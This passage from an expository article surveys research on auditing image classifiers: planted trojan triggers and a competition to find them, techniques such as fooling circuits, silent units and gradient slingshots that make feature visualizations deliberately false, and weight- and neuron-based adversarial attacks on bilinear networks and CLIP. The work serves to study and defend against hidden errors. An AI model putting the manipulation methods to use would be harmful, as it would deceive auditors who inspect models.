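| half of the trigger and one other cell | 1, 0 | 1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0.33 |

The third map could come from an edge detector. Such a map scores well because a sticker has many edges, even though the map contains no information about the network.

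The second map might be the best explanation of the four. If the network recognises the smiley by its eyes alone, a map that marks only the eyes is right but loses a third of the possible score. The mask records where the researchers put the patch, but nobody knows which parts of the patch the network uses. The score also penalises maps made of scattered dots, which gradient methods often produce, and favours the solid blocks that occlusion produces. Some of occlusion's lead may therefore come from the shape of its maps.

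The class-universal triggers may also pose a problem, because the paper describes the 100 photographs only as not belonging to the target class. If some of them showed a green star on something other than a wallet, the network had learned to ignore that star, and a correct map should not have highlighted it.

Even a method with a perfect score would be of limited use for finding errors, because the engineer needs a photograph containing the trigger to make the map. A smiley in the middle of a landscape is easy to see without the map.

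### What people recognised in the pictures

The researchers therefore also tested methods that produce pictures of a trigger without needing a photograph that contains it. Seven came from earlier work:

- TABOR, a security tool that tries to reconstruct a trigger by searching for a pattern that produces the target class.
- Four variants of feature visualization. Two optimize an image for the target class's output, and two for each of the ten neurons in the layer before it that raise this output most. In each pair, one builds the image from waves (the Fourier version) and the other uses a small network to compute the colours (the CPPN version).
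- Patches optimized pixel by pixel, like the toaster sticker.
- Feature-level patches made by altering activations inside an image generator.

The other two methods were SNAFUE and a new way of making feature-level patches. The original feature-level method adjusts a generator's activations and produces one patch per optimization. The new version trains the generator's weights instead. The generator produces patches, a program pastes them into photographs, and training updates the weights so that later patches fool the network more often. The trained generator can then produce more patches with very little computation. A person can compare many variations and see what they share, although a single generator might repeat the same misleading motif in all of them.

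For each trojan, every method produced 100 pictures, and the researchers kept the ten with the best loss. Participants saw these ten and chose which of eight options the pictures resembled. The options were images for patch and style triggers, and words for natural features. For the donut trigger, the alternatives included "croissant", "muffin" and "cupcake". There were ten surveys, one for each method and one that combined all nine. Each had 100 participants, and nobody took more than one. The researchers discarded the answers of anyone who failed an attention check.

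The table gives the percentage of correct answers. Random guessing would give 12.5%.

| Method | Patch | Style | Natural feature | All 12 trojans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TABOR | 20 | 27 | 9 | 18 |
| Fourier visualization, inner neurons | 11 | 18 | 7 | 12 |
| Fourier visualization, target class | 12 | 13 | 11 | 12 |
| CPPN visualization, inner neurons | 29 | 10 | 33 | 24 |
| CPPN visualization, target class | 62 | 6 | 45 | 37 |
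| pixel-by-pixel patches | 48 | 18 | 25 | 30 |
| generator with altered activations | 51 | 12 | 80 | 47 |
| generator with trained weights | 42 | 13 | 71 | 42 |
| SNAFUE | 29 | 10 | 77 | 39 |
| all nine methods together | 58 | 8 | 81 | 49 |

No method reached 50% overall, largely because none could recover the style triggers. On the other eight trojans, four methods averaged more than 50%, and the generator with altered activations reached 65%. The two generator methods and SNAFUE were especially good at recovering natural features, perhaps because their pictures tend to show whole objects. A style affects the entire image, so a small patch is less suited to showing it.

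The ranking of the best methods is uncertain. Altering the generator's activations let 98% of participants recognise the fork, while training its weights let only 1% do so. For the strawberry, training the weights did better, with 69% against 10%. The two methods differ by 6 percentage points on average, with a standard error of about 13 across the 12 trojans, so a different choice of triggers could easily have reversed their order.

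TABOR had the highest average for style triggers, but Casper and colleagues doubt that it found anything. Its pictures looked like noise, and they suspect that participants who had to choose picked the option the noise most resembled. The same effect can lower a score. No participant recognised the jellybeans from SNAFUE's pictures, which would almost never happen if 100 people guessed at random. The 12.5% baseline is therefore only a rough guide. Showing participants pictures made from the network before the researchers planted the trojans would give a better baseline for each question.

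Participants averaged 49% when they saw every method's pictures together, but would have averaged 72% if they had always relied on the most useful method for each trojan. They recognised the smiley 97% of the time from the CPPN visualizations of the target class alone, and only 70% of the time when the other methods' pictures were shown too. An engineer looking for an unknown error has the same difficulty, because they can't know beforehand which pictures to trust.

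The results are also relevant to attacks that start from descriptions of single neurons. With the CPPN version, pictures of the target class's output were more useful than pictures of the ten neurons that contribute most to it (37% versus 24%). Casper and colleagues suggest that the network recognises a trigger through many neurons together, and that single neurons also respond to unrelated features.

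A smaller experiment tested SNAFUE's search directly. The researchers added the actual patch triggers to its pool of natural images, and SNAFUE returned the right one among its ten results in only two of four cases. The triggers work more than 90% of the time, so the other two should easily have passed the final screening if they had reached it. SNAFUE's exclusion step may have discarded them as too similar to the target, because a network trained to classify any image containing a smiley as a bullfrog will probably classify the smiley alone that way too. If so, SNAFUE should have missed the two universal triggers and found the two class-universal ones, but the paper does not report which two it found.

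Surveys are expensive, so the researchers also tried CLIP as a judge. They gave it the same pictures and options and converted its similarity scores into confidences. For the nine methods, CLIP's average confidence in the right answer was between 0.06 and 0.21, while people averaged between 12% and 47%. Its confidence in "fork" was never above 0.05. Casper and colleagues concluded that people were the better judges, but the comparison puts CLIP at a disadvantage. CLIP scored each picture separately, and for most methods the researchers averaged its ten confidences, whereas a person could look at all ten pictures and answer from the clearest.

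### The competition and the four secret triggers

In September 2023, the researchers opened the benchmark to others in a competition at SaTML, a conference on secure and trustworthy machine learning. Entrants had six months to beat the score of 49% with a new method, for a $4,000 prize. They submitted ten pictures or captions for each of the 12 trojans, and the organisers tested these on another 100 participants. Entrants could also win $1,000 for each secret trigger they identified, by any means, in four further natural-feature trojans.

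*The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition* (Casper, Yun and colleagues, 2024) describes the methods and results. Yun and colleagues set a record with a modified version of the generator with trained weights. MIT CSAIL's *Challenges and Prizes* ranks Moore and colleagues second, Nicolson third, and Tagade and Rumbelow fourth. Nguyen entered only the challenge on secret triggers, using SNAFUE.

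| Entry | Spoon → lawn mower | Carrot → drum | Chair → coho salmon | Potted plant → punching bag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yun and colleagues | wooden spoon | carrot | chair | flowerpot |
| Nicolson | spoon | carrot | chair | potted plant |
| Moore and colleagues | spoon | basket (wrong) | chair | potted plant |
| Tagade and Rumbelow | spoon | carrot | chair | Christmas tree (wrong) |
| Nguyen | spoon | barrel (wrong) | white dog (wrong) | boxing gloves (wrong) |

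These triggers are weaker than most of the public ones, with success rates from 17.6% for the chair to 40.0% for the potted plant. Four of the five entries still identified the chair without a list of options.

Nicolson's method, TextCAVs, produces words and no pictures. CLIP represents a word such as "spoon" as a list of numbers, and Nicolson trained a linear layer to convert such lists into directions among the tested network's own activations. The dot product of this direction with the gradient of the output for "lawn mower" estimates how quickly that output rises as the activations become more spoon-like. On its own, this would mostly return reasonable associations such as grass. TextCAVs therefore subtracts the value for the same word in an ordinary ImageNet network. If "grass" scored 0.9 in the tested network and 0.8 in the ordinary one, while "spoon" scored 0.5 and −0.1, the differences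 would be 0.1 and 0.6, and "spoon" would come out on top. (These numbers are invented.)

Yun and colleagues also compared the network's predictions with those of a network that had no trojans. Their entry and Nicolson's were the only ones to identify all four secret triggers. Having a clean network for comparison is a big advantage, but it isn't possible for a natural error, because no copy of the network exists without the error. A separately trained network could stand in for the clean copy, but it would reveal only the errors that the two networks don't share. In Mu and Andreas's experiments, it might have exposed the igloo, which misled only one network, but not the blue water, which misled several.

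Moore and colleagues optimized a patch, had a CLIP-based tool describe it, and used the description and a second image generator to redraw the patch more clearly. Moore and Shriver list a caption for each result in their code repository. The captions for the clownfish, fork, donut and green star are correct. The caption for the jaguar style describes a dog standing in the grass. That trojan's target class is the vizsla, a dog breed, so the method seems to have drawn the target even though it penalises patches that resemble it.

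Nguyen's guess of boxing gloves raises a different problem. The target class for that trojan is "punching bag", and boxing gloves probably appear in many photographs of punching bags. The network may well have learned to treat gloves as evidence for that class, just as another network learned to treat noodles as evidence for "wok". The guess would then correctly explain the network's behaviour, but the competition scored it as wrong because the researchers had planted something else. A network trained on a million ordinary photographs has many correct explanations besides the planted trojan, and nobody has recorded them.

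Across both rounds, Casper and colleagues report that several methods have helped people find all the patch and natural-feature triggers. Style triggers remain hard to find. The competition's report leaves open whether this is because current methods cannot depict a style or because survey participants cannot recognise one.

### Whether success carries over to natural errors

Casper and colleagues acknowledge that training tends to tie a trojan's trigger to its target unusually strongly, so a tool that finds the clownfish could still miss a natural error with a weaker cause. For the strength of triggers they cite *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (2023), a paper on identifying poisoned training examples. But that paper assumes that triggers are strong, on the grounds that if some other feature in the data were stronger, an attacker could have used it as a more effective trigger. It also argues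 that, without such an assumption, the line between a trigger and a natural feature is largely artificial. This point supports the benchmark, since it suggests that a planted fork and a naturally learned one may not be very different to the network.

The success rates suggest that strength matters less than the objection implies. Casper and colleagues also used SNAFUE to repeat earlier copy/paste attacks on a ResNet18 and measured how often its patches worked. For the six attacks designed to work on a whole source class, such as grey whale to great white shark, the average success rate of the ten patches ranged from 24% to 41%. The natural-feature trojans are only slightly stronger, at 31% to 43%. The comparison is rough, since the networks differ and SNAFUE had selected its patches for their effect. Within the benchmark, the style triggers work at least 82% of the time and nobody could find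 them, while the much weaker natural features were the easiest to find with the best methods.

Planting deliberately weak trojans would test the objection more directly, but making the trigger fainter may not be enough to weaken the trojan. *When Stronger Triggers Backfire* (2026) analyses simple statistical classifiers mathematically and finds that as the trigger used in training gets stronger, the attack's success rises to a peak and then declines. Researchers would therefore have to measure each trojan's effect after planting it.

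In reply to the objection, the organisers concede in *Announcing the CNN Interpretability Competition* that not all real errors resemble trojans, and they present the benchmark as only a "basic sanity check". On that view, passing is little evidence of how a tool will do on harder cases, but failing should count heavily against it. The 2023 paper treats failure more cautiously, because 12 trojans and a multiple-choice survey could give an unrepresentative result. TABOR, for example, failed on the researchers' larger triggers, although they had first reproduced its original success with small ones.

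The benchmark is also easier than a real search for reasons other than strength. Participants see the right answer among eight options, and the researchers chose objects that most people can recognise. The researchers also give the tools the target class, while someone checking an ordinary network must choose among 1,000. Because the researchers paired triggers with targets at random, a fork looks out of place in a picture meant to represent a cicada. Natural errors often involve something that resembles a legitimate feature, as the seams of a baseball resemble the teeth of a shark, so a person could look at one without noticing anything wrong.

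A copy/paste attack could at least remove the help that participants get from the eight options. Participants would describe the pictures in their own words, and a program would paste the object they named into photographs and record how often the model predicted the target class. This doesn't require a known answer, so researchers could run the same procedure on planted and natural errors and see whether the tools that do well on one also do well on the other.

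## Feature visualizations that can be faked

Casper and colleagues planted errors in a network and checked whether pictures made from it revealed them. In *Don't trust your eyes*, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) instead made a network produce false feature visualizations while leaving its behaviour on photographs almost unchanged. Because these visualizations are deliberately false, a copy/paste test should reject an explanation based on them.

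### Altering the picture but not the behaviour

None of the images that an optimizer passes through on the way from random noise to a finished feature visualization looks much like a photograph. Geirhos and colleagues exploited this with a "fooling circuit" of six connected units, which they added to the end of Inception-V1. In their example, unit F responds to feathers and unit D to donuts. Unit E is a small separate network that outputs 1 for a photograph and 0 for a synthetic image. The other three units combine these outputs, using a large constant k:

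B = max(0, D − k × E)

C = max(0, F + k × E − k)

A = B + C

Unit A replaces F as the network's output for "feather". The table shows how A behaves when k = 100, using invented activations.

| Input | D (donut) | F (feather) | E | B | C | A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| photograph of a feather | 1 | 12 | 1 | 0 | 12 | 12 |
| synthetic image of a donut | 15 | 2 | 0 | 15 | 0 | 15 |
| photograph of a donut | 9 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 2 |

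A always equals F on photographs, so the network still recognises feathers and ignores donuts. Visualizing A produces a donut, however, because A equals D on synthetic images.

The researchers trained E on about 1.28 million photographs and 472,500 images from various stages of the visualization process, and it classified 99.49% of held-out images correctly. They then gave every class its own circuit, so that each class showed the visualization of the class 100 places away in the list. The network's accuracy fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%. They could also make a unit show the Mona Lisa by replacing D with a filter that contains a copy of the picture.

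Their other method needs no classifier and works because images optimized for a unit usually activate it far more strongly than any photograph does. The researchers added "silent units" to a middle layer of a ResNet-50, each with a negative offset that keeps its output at zero for photographs. For example, if photographs never push a filter's response above 10, an offset of −10 keeps the output at 0, but a visualization that reaches 40 produces an output of 30. The silent unit then dominates the optimization and steers it towards a chosen picture. All 512 units in the layer produced nearly identical visualizations, and the network's accuracy didn't change.

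Anyone who inspects the architecture can notice these extra parts. Bareeva, Höhne and colleagues (2024), in *Manipulating Feature Visualizations with Gradient Slingshots*, therefore adjusted only the existing weights. They chose a target image and considered the region between it and the noise where visualization starts. In this region, they trained the unit's activation to follow:

activation = constant − (γ ÷ 2) × (distance to the target image)²

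Here γ is a positive constant. Plain gradient ascent on this function moves the image straight towards the target and covers the same fraction of the remaining distance at each step. If that fraction is a tenth, about 0.5% of the distance remains after 50 steps. A second term in the training loss penalises changes to the network's activations on ordinary photographs.

The proof covers only gradient ascent without regularization, but the attack also worked with some common regularized methods. The researchers modified a ResNet-50 to try to make the visualization of its "wolf spider" output unit look like a picture of a Dalmatian holding a tennis ball. The new visualization had the dog's eyes and spotted fur and the ball's green color, but not the picture's layout. The network's accuracy fell from 76.1% to 75.1%.

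### Visualizations in an unaltered network

Geirhos and colleagues also checked whether an ordinary Inception-V1 processes visualizations and photographs differently. They made ten visualizations for each of ten random classes and recorded the activations in every layer. They then measured the similarity s between two images in a layer by rank correlation, which is high when the same activations are large for both. To make layers comparable, they rescaled the result:

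relative similarity = (s for a visualization and a photograph of its class − s for photographs of different classes) ÷ (s for photographs of the same class − s for photographs of different classes)

A value of 1 means a visualization of a cat resembles a cat photograph as much as another cat photograph does, and 0 means the visualization resembles the cat photograph no more than a photograph of an aeroplane does. The value stayed near 0 through roughly the first two thirds of the layers and rose only in the last third. The researchers concluded that visualizations do not explain how the network processes natural images.

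Unfamiliar content alone doesn't explain this gap. Except in the last few layers, activations were more similar between two photographs of the same class from NINCO, a dataset whose objects belong to no ImageNet class, than between a visualization and a photograph of the same class. Layout may explain part of the gap, because the correlation compares activations position by position, and a visualization often repeats a motif across the whole image, while a photograph may show a single object near the centre. Averaging each channel over all positions before comparing would show how much layout matters.

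The result also applies only to visualizations of output classes in one network, not to the inner-layer icons in an activation atlas. And a visualization could pass this check and still mislead. Geirhos and colleagues give the example of a unit that responds to grass but whose visualization shows realistic cows on grass. Pasting in a cow without grass, and grass without a cow, would reveal the mistake.

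### What the strongest activation leaves open

In the theoretical part of the paper, Geirhos and colleagues ask whether knowing a unit's highest and lowest activations, and the images that produce them, is enough to predict its activation for a new image. They treat the unit as a function f that turns an image into a number between 0 and 1. They assume a perfect visualization, which gives both images and the values of those activations.

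Two units can have identical visualizations but respond very differently to other inputs. For example, two units might each receive a single number between 0 and 1, with outputs that rise from 0 at input 0 to 1 at input 1. Their visualizations are identical because both units have their minimum and maximum at the same inputs. If one stays near 0 until input 0.5 and then rises steeply, while the other is almost at 1 by input 0.5 and then rises slowly, any single prediction for their output at 0.5 will be wrong by about 0.5 or more for at least one of them. In the worst case, predicting from the visualizations is therefore no better than always guessing 0.5.

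Geirhos and colleagues prove that the same problem exists for neural networks in general, and even for functions that only rise or only fall. For every such function and every way of predicting its activations from the visualization, another function of the same kind has the same visualization but differs from the prediction by at least half the range between minimum and maximum. A reader also can't reliably tell whether a new image will produce an activation closer to the maximum or the minimum. The researchers could guarantee exact predictions only for constant functions and straight-line functions of a single input.

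This worst-case result shows that feature visualizations aren't guaranteed to be reliable. It doesn't show that they usually mislead people about networks trained on photographs, and the researchers leave that question open. A copy/paste test adds information that feature visualizations lack, because it measures the network's response to a new image. Predicting the network's responses to other images still requires assuming that similar images have similar effects.

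### Altered networks with ordinary pictures

A visualization can also stay the same when the network's behaviour changes. *Auditing Visualizations* (Denain and Steinhardt, 2022) compared 24 unusual ResNet-50s with 12 normal ones that differed from each other only in their random seeds. It tested four attribution methods and one kind of feature visualization, the caricature. A caricature is an image optimized to produce activations in one layer similar to those of a given photograph.

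They used each method on 50 photographs and calculated an anomaly score for each picture:

anomaly score = average distance from the normal networks' pictures ÷ average distance between the normal networks' pictures

A method flagged any network whose average score was higher than that of every normal network. The table gives the number of networks flagged, calculated from the published proportions.

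| Change to the network | Networks | Guided backpropagation | Integrated gradients | Grad-CAM | Guided Grad-CAM | Caricatures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| trained on noisy, restyled or adversarial images | 10 | 9 | 10 | 9 | 9 | 10 |
| backdoor | 6 | 4 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| class number written on some training images | 4 | 2 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| one class missing from the training images | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
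| faces blurred in the training images | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The ordinary accuracy of most networks in the first row had already fallen noticeably, so a simple accuracy test would have flagged them too. No method flagged more than seven of the other 14 networks. The results changed slightly with other distance measures. With one, for example, guided backpropagation flagged one of the three networks with a missing class.

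A missing class is hard to notice in this test, because 50 random photographs have only about a 5% chance of including one from that class. Denain and Steinhardt therefore also checked whether the anomaly scores were higher for photographs on which a network behaved unusually. They measured this with AUROC, the probability that a random unusual photograph scores higher than a random normal one, where 0.5 is chance. The attribution methods reached at least 0.94 on every backdoor. For the missing classes, only two of the 33 results were above 0.7, even though half the photographs now came from the missing class.

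The researchers designed the tests to be easy, so they regard failures as strong evidence against a method and passes as weak evidence for it. But a program compared the pictures by measuring the distance between them, and a person might have noticed a small detail that barely affected that distance.

### Photographs as a check on the visualization

Bareeva and colleagues suggest defending against their attack by looking at the photographs that activate a unit most. They demonstrated this on a CLIP-based weapon detector that they had trained to label assault rifles as "non-weapon". They then altered the network so that the visualization of its rifle feature resembled a gentoo penguin. Someone who relied on the visualization would miss the error, but the 100 photographs that activated the feature most contained no penguins. The AUROC for recognising rifles remained 1.00, while that for penguins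 rose from 0.50 to 0.62.

Photographs are also worth looking at when nobody has tampered with the network. In *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) showed ten people images that activated an Inception-V1 channel very strongly or very weakly. They then chose which of two new photographs would activate it strongly. They were right 82% of the time after seeing synthetic images and 92% after seeing photographs. In a second experiment, 23 people did the same task and were right 72% of the time after seeing synthetic images and 91% after seeing photographs.

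This comparison may favour photographs, because the test images were also photographs with extreme activations. Borowski and colleagues reply that explanations are mainly meant to show how units behave on natural inputs, which someone choosing an object to paste also needs to know. But their participants only had to match images, whereas someone designing a copy/paste attack must decide which part of a photograph matters.

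Checking a unit's top photographs doesn't fully protect against manipulation either. Nanfack, Eickenberg and Belilovsky (2024), in *From Feature Visualization to Visual Circuits*, adjusted a network's weights to raise a layer's activations for all images close to two target photographs. In AlexNet, this changed both the synthetic visualizations and the top photographs, and most channels in the altered layer ended up with the same ones. Bareeva and colleagues object that this method, ProxPulse, doesn't explicitly preserve the network's inner activations, so it may change what a unit does as well as its picture. If a channel now responds to the target photographs, its new visualization correctly describes the altered network.

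### Pasting in the object from a fake

Geirhos and colleagues report no copy/paste test of their fakes. The outcomes below are derived from how the fakes work and are not measurements.

Suppose an engineer sees the donut, concludes that donuts count as evidence for "feather", and pastes one into a photograph of a hat. If unit E classifies the edited image as a photograph, A equals F, which barely responds to donuts. The "feather" logit should hardly change, so the explanation fails the test. Pasting in a feather should raise the logit.

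The test could miss the fake if E misclassified the collage as a synthetic image. With the activations given above for the photograph of a donut, A would then be 9 instead of 2. Such errors are probably uncommon. On 5,878 NINCO photographs, the network with fooling circuits gave the same label as the original 98.6% of the time, and the network with silent units always did. But a pasted object has sharp edges that these photographs lack, and a collage might also activate a silent unit. An auditor can't compare the altered network with the original, so the test needs several photographs and ways of pasting.

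For the weapon detector, the faked visualization suggests that penguins push an image towards "non-weapon". Pasting a penguin into a photograph of a pistol should have little more effect than pasting in a control patch that covers the same area, while pasting in an assault rifle should push the image strongly towards "non-weapon". The penguin may have some effect, given the AUROC of 0.62. In the "wolf spider" example, a photograph of a Dalmatian became the one that activated the unit most. If pasting in a Dalmatian raises that unit's activation, the test is still working, because the altered network now responds to Dalmatians.

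If the fake concerns an inner unit, the test should also record that unit's activation, as with the igloo. Even then, a lack of effect doesn't prove that someone faked the picture, because Carter and colleagues found that objects suggested by an unaltered network's icons sometimes have no effect either. An auditor also couldn't learn from the penguin's failure that the feature detects rifles. The photographs that activate the feature most would suggest rifles, and the auditor could then paste one in to see whether the detector treats rifles as harmless.

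## Attacks computed from weights and from CLIP's neurons

Feature visualizations can mislead because an altered network may process the optimizer's images differently from photographs. An explanation computed from the weights uses no such images. In *Bilinear MLPs enable weight-based mechanistic interpretability*, Pearce, Dooms and colleagues (2024) studied a type of layer whose weights show which patterns count towards each class, and used those weights to construct attacks without running the network on any image.

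### A quadratic form for each class

An ordinary layer computes weighted sums of its inputs and then applies a nonlinear function to each sum separately. The most common function, ReLU, replaces negative numbers with zero, so the weights that matter vary from image to image. A bilinear layer has no such function. Each of its hidden units multiplies two weighted sums of the input x, with weights a and b:

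hidden unit = (a · x) × (b · x)

Each logit is a weighted sum of the hidden units. When multiplied out, it contains only products of two inputs, which makes it a quadratic form. Linear algebra provides a simpler way to write any quadratic form:

logit = λ₁ × (v₁ · x)² + λ₂ × (v₂ · x)² + …

The vectors v are the eigenvectors of the form, and the numbers λ are its eigenvalues. Pearce and colleagues convert each eigenvector into a picture with one value per pixel. An image that matches the picture raises the logit if the eigenvalue is positive and lowers it if the eigenvalue is negative. Because of the square, an image that matches the sign-reversed picture has the same effect.

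The researchers trained small networks on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing pictures. For the digit 5, the two strongest positive eigenvectors respond to the horizontal stroke at the top, at different heights. For trousers, the top eigenvector responds to the gap between the legs. Most eigenvalues are close to zero. In the earlier paper *Weight-based Decomposition*, Pearce, Dooms and Rigg (2024) kept only ten eigenvectors per digit and lost less than 1% in accuracy.

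Pearce and colleagues also tried a challenge with a known answer, set by Casper in 2023. A network labels a digit "true" if it resembles one particular picture of a 1 or that picture's negative. In a bilinear network trained on this task, one eigenvector dominated, and it showed the 1. Earlier researchers had solved the challenge on the original network, but they needed the dataset and a hint about what to look for.

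### From an eigenvector to a mask

An eigenvector also suggests how to change an image, as an invented classifier with two pixels and two classes illustrates. Its logits are:

logit A = (2x₁ + x₂) × (x₁ + 2x₂) = 2x₁² + 5x₁x₂ + 2x₂²

logit B = (2x₁) × (2x₁) = 4x₁²

The eigenvectors for A are (0.71, 0.71), with eigenvalue 4.5, and (0.71, −0.71), with eigenvalue −0.5. Class A therefore mainly needs both pixels to be bright. For B, the only eigenvector that matters is (1, 0), with eigenvalue 4, so B needs only the first pixel.

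Adding (1, 0) to push an image from A to B also increases the match with A's main eigenvector, (0.71, 0.71), because it brightens the first pixel. A better mask would have a dot product of 1 with (1, 0) and 0 with (0.71, 0.71). Only (1, −1), which brightens the first pixel and darkens the second, satisfies both conditions.

| Image | Pixels | Logit A | Logit B | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| unaltered | (2, 2) | 36 | 16 | A |
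| with B's eigenvector added | (3, 2) | 56 | 36 | A |
| with the mask added | (3, 1) | 35 | 36 | B |
| with the mask's values swapped | (1, 3) | 35 | 4 | A |

Pearce and colleagues used the pseudoinverse to do the same for ten positive eigenvectors at once. They made masks for the digit 3 and added them to MNIST digits. As a baseline, they randomly rearranged each mask's pixels, like the swapped values in the last row. The real masks reduced accuracy significantly more than the rearranged ones, and the network misread more digits as a 3. The paper shows the size of the effect only in a plot and reports no masks for Fashion-MNIST.

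The baseline shows that not every change of that strength would have worked as well. However, a rearranged mask looks like noise, and the researchers had trained this network on noisy images to make it tolerate noise. Masks computed for other digits would be a stricter comparison, since they should cause errors towards those digits, not towards 3.

The masks are also weak evidence of whether a person has read the eigenvectors correctly, because they are computed algebraically from the weights, and the mask for 3 doesn't look like a 3. Another of the paper's attacks is closer to a copy/paste test. In a network trained without noise, the eigenvectors had large values near the border of the image, where digits rarely have any ink. This suggests that marks near the border affect the label, which is a weakness a person could describe. The researchers restricted a mask to border pixels that are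 active in fewer than 1% of the images, and it still caused more errors than the random baseline.

### Why ordinary networks are harder

With ReLU, a logit is no longer a single quadratic form, so it has no exact set of eigenvectors to compute. Depth is a problem even for bilinear networks. Pearce, Dooms and Rigg decomposed a network with two bilinear layers, but the number of eigenvectors grows exponentially with the number of layers, and they doubt that this decomposition alone would be useful for realistic models. To decompose a single layer inside a deep network, someone must first decide which of its outputs are meaningful, and the usual methods for choosing them rely on data as well as weights.

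One alternative is to approximate an ordinary network. In *Converting MLPs into Polynomials in Closed Form*, Belrose and Rigg (2025) derived formulas for the linear or quadratic function that best matches a ReLU network with one hidden layer. On MNIST, the quadratic version explained over 95% of the variance in the network's outputs. They then found the ten patterns that matter most to the linear version and removed them from every test image. Removing four reduced the ReLU network's accuracy to below 50%, and removing all ten reduced it almost to chance, although people could still read the digits.

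The "best match" depends on the images the network is expected to receive. Belrose and Rigg assumed a mixture of Gaussian distributions, which describes MNIST well enough that people struggle to tell its samples from real digits. Photographs are far more varied, and a collage with a baseball beside a whale is unusual even among photographs. An approximation that is accurate on typical images could be wrong on the images a copy/paste attack uses.

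### Written labels

CLIP is much larger than these digit classifiers and can, in a limited sense, be used to describe its own features in words. It has an image encoder and a text encoder that each produce a list of numbers. Training on captioned images from the internet makes the two lists similar when the text fits the image. To classify a photograph, CLIP compares it with a sentence for each class, such as "a photo of a dog", and chooses the class whose sentence is most similar.

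*Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (Goh, Olah and colleagues, 2021) reported neurons in CLIP that respond to the same subject in photographs, drawings and writing. One responds to spiders, to Spider-Man and to the written word "spider". This suggested that a written word could stand in for the object, so the researchers put false labels on everyday items. One was the apple marked "iPod", the attack that Hernandez and colleagues later imitated. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI discovers AI neuron previously known only from humans*, the label was a handwritten note.

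Goh and colleagues measured how often such attacks work by writing a word at eight fixed positions on 1,000 ImageNet validation images. They did not count an attack as a success if the network had already assigned the image to the target class. The table shows four of the attacks, which changed between 7% and 8.5% of the pixels.

| Text | Target class | Source of the idea | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
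| trash | waste container | inspecting neurons | 95.4% |
| shark | great white shark | trying short class names | 62.2% |
| meow | Siamese cat | inspecting neurons | 46.5% |
| three dollar signs | piggy bank | inspecting neurons | 36.4% |

The attacks differ in how much they reveal about the neurons. Writing "shark" to get "great white shark" resembles pasting in a picture of the target, and "trash" is nearly another name for what a waste container holds. The dollar signs are more informative because the neuron's description predicts an error that few people would expect. OpenAI's *Multimodal neurons* describes a "finance neuron" that responds to both piggy banks and dollar signs. According to *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, this neuron also responds to "price" and "cheap". Writing those words on the same photographs, with unrelated words of similar length as a control,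 would test the description further.

*Pixels still beat text* tested CLIP on images from CIFAR-10, a ten-class dataset, with photographs of handwritten class names pasted into them. CLIP's accuracy was 87.37% on the plain images and 100% when each image carried the name of its correct class, so the labels corrected every mistake CLIP had made. It is less clear whether a false label causes a mistake in the ordinary sense, because a list of classes such as "apple" and "iPod" does not include "an apple with a note on it".

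### What a neuron adds to CLIP's output

Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt (2024), in *Interpreting the Second-Order Effects of Neurons in CLIP*, looked for errors that involve objects rather than written text. They studied versions of CLIP whose image encoder is a vision transformer, which cuts an image into square patches and represents each one by a list of numbers called a token. An additional class token gathers information from the others and becomes the encoder's output. Attention layers move information between tokens and alternate with MLP layers, which process each token separately and contain the neurons.

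In the ResNet-18 that Mu and Andreas studied, the last layer's weights show how a neuron affects each class. Here the route is longer. The amount that a CLIP neuron adds directly to the output is almost the same for every image. Researchers can also switch a neuron off and measure the change, but other parts of the network often compensate for the loss. Gandelsman and colleagues therefore measured what a neuron writes into the tokens and what later attention layers carry from there to the output. They call this its second-order effect:

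second-order effect = sum over later attention heads and all tokens of (neuron's activation at the token × attention to the token × fixed vector)

An attention layer contains several attention heads, each of which determines which tokens it draws from. The fixed vector depends only on the network's weights, while the activation and the attention depend on the image.

Each neuron had a significant second-order effect on fewer than 2% of images, and its effects on different images pointed in roughly the same direction. In the ninth layer of a 12-layer CLIP, a single direction per neuron explained 48.2% of the variation in second-order effects, compared with 11.0% for the effects measured by switching neurons off. Replacing every second-order effect with its one-direction approximation hardly changed CLIP's accuracy on ImageNet.

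CLIP represents images and texts in the same space, so the researchers could describe each direction as a weighted sum of words. For each direction, an algorithm searched the 30,000 most common English words for a small set whose weighted sum came close to it. With 128 words per neuron, CLIP's accuracy was close to the original. The top words for one neuron were "motorhome", "yacht", "cirrus" and "cabriolet", and the images on which it had the largest effect included both boats and cars.

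These words describe what the neuron adds to the output. For an attack to work, a yacht must also activate the neuron, and the calculation doesn't establish that it does. The researchers checked this by comparing the words with the images that produced the largest effects, and the two generally matched.

### From words to misleading images

To make CLIP mistake a dog for a deer, for example, the method works as follows:

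1. Subtract the text representation of "dog" from that of "deer". The result is the direction from the correct class to the wrong one.
2. Choose the 100 neurons in layers 8 to 10 whose own directions have the largest dot products with it, positive or negative.
3. Score each word by multiplying its weight in a neuron's description by that neuron's dot product, then adding up the results over all 100 neurons. Remove synonyms of "deer" and keep the top 25 words.
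4. Have a language model, Llama 3, write short image descriptions that mention a dog and as many of the words as possible, but no deer. Choose ten of them at random.
5. Generate ten images from each description with a text-to-image model, and remove by hand any image that shows a deer or lacks a dog.

In an invented example, two neurons have dot products of 0.5 and 0.3. "Meadow" has a weight of 0.6 in the first neuron's description and 0 in the second's, so its score is 0.30. "Frost" has weights of 0.2 and 0.7, so its score is 0.10 + 0.21 = 0.31. A word can therefore rank highly by appearing in several descriptions, even if it isn't the main word in the most important one.

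Gandelsman and colleagues tested five pairs of CIFAR-10 classes, with CLIP choosing between the two classes in each. They compared their method with three others. One used 100 random neurons, another used descriptions based on switching neurons off, and the third used no neurons and chose words whose text representations were closest to the direction from step 1. The table gives the number of misleading images per 100, averaged over three runs, with standard deviations in brackets.

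| Correct class → wrong class | Second-order effects | Similar words | Switching neurons off | Random neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| dog → deer | 22.7 (0.5) | 3.3 (0.9) | 6.3 (4.8) | 0.3 (0.5) |
| bird → frog | 8.0 (4.5) | 5.0 (2.9) | 1.0 (1.4) | 0.3 (0.5) |
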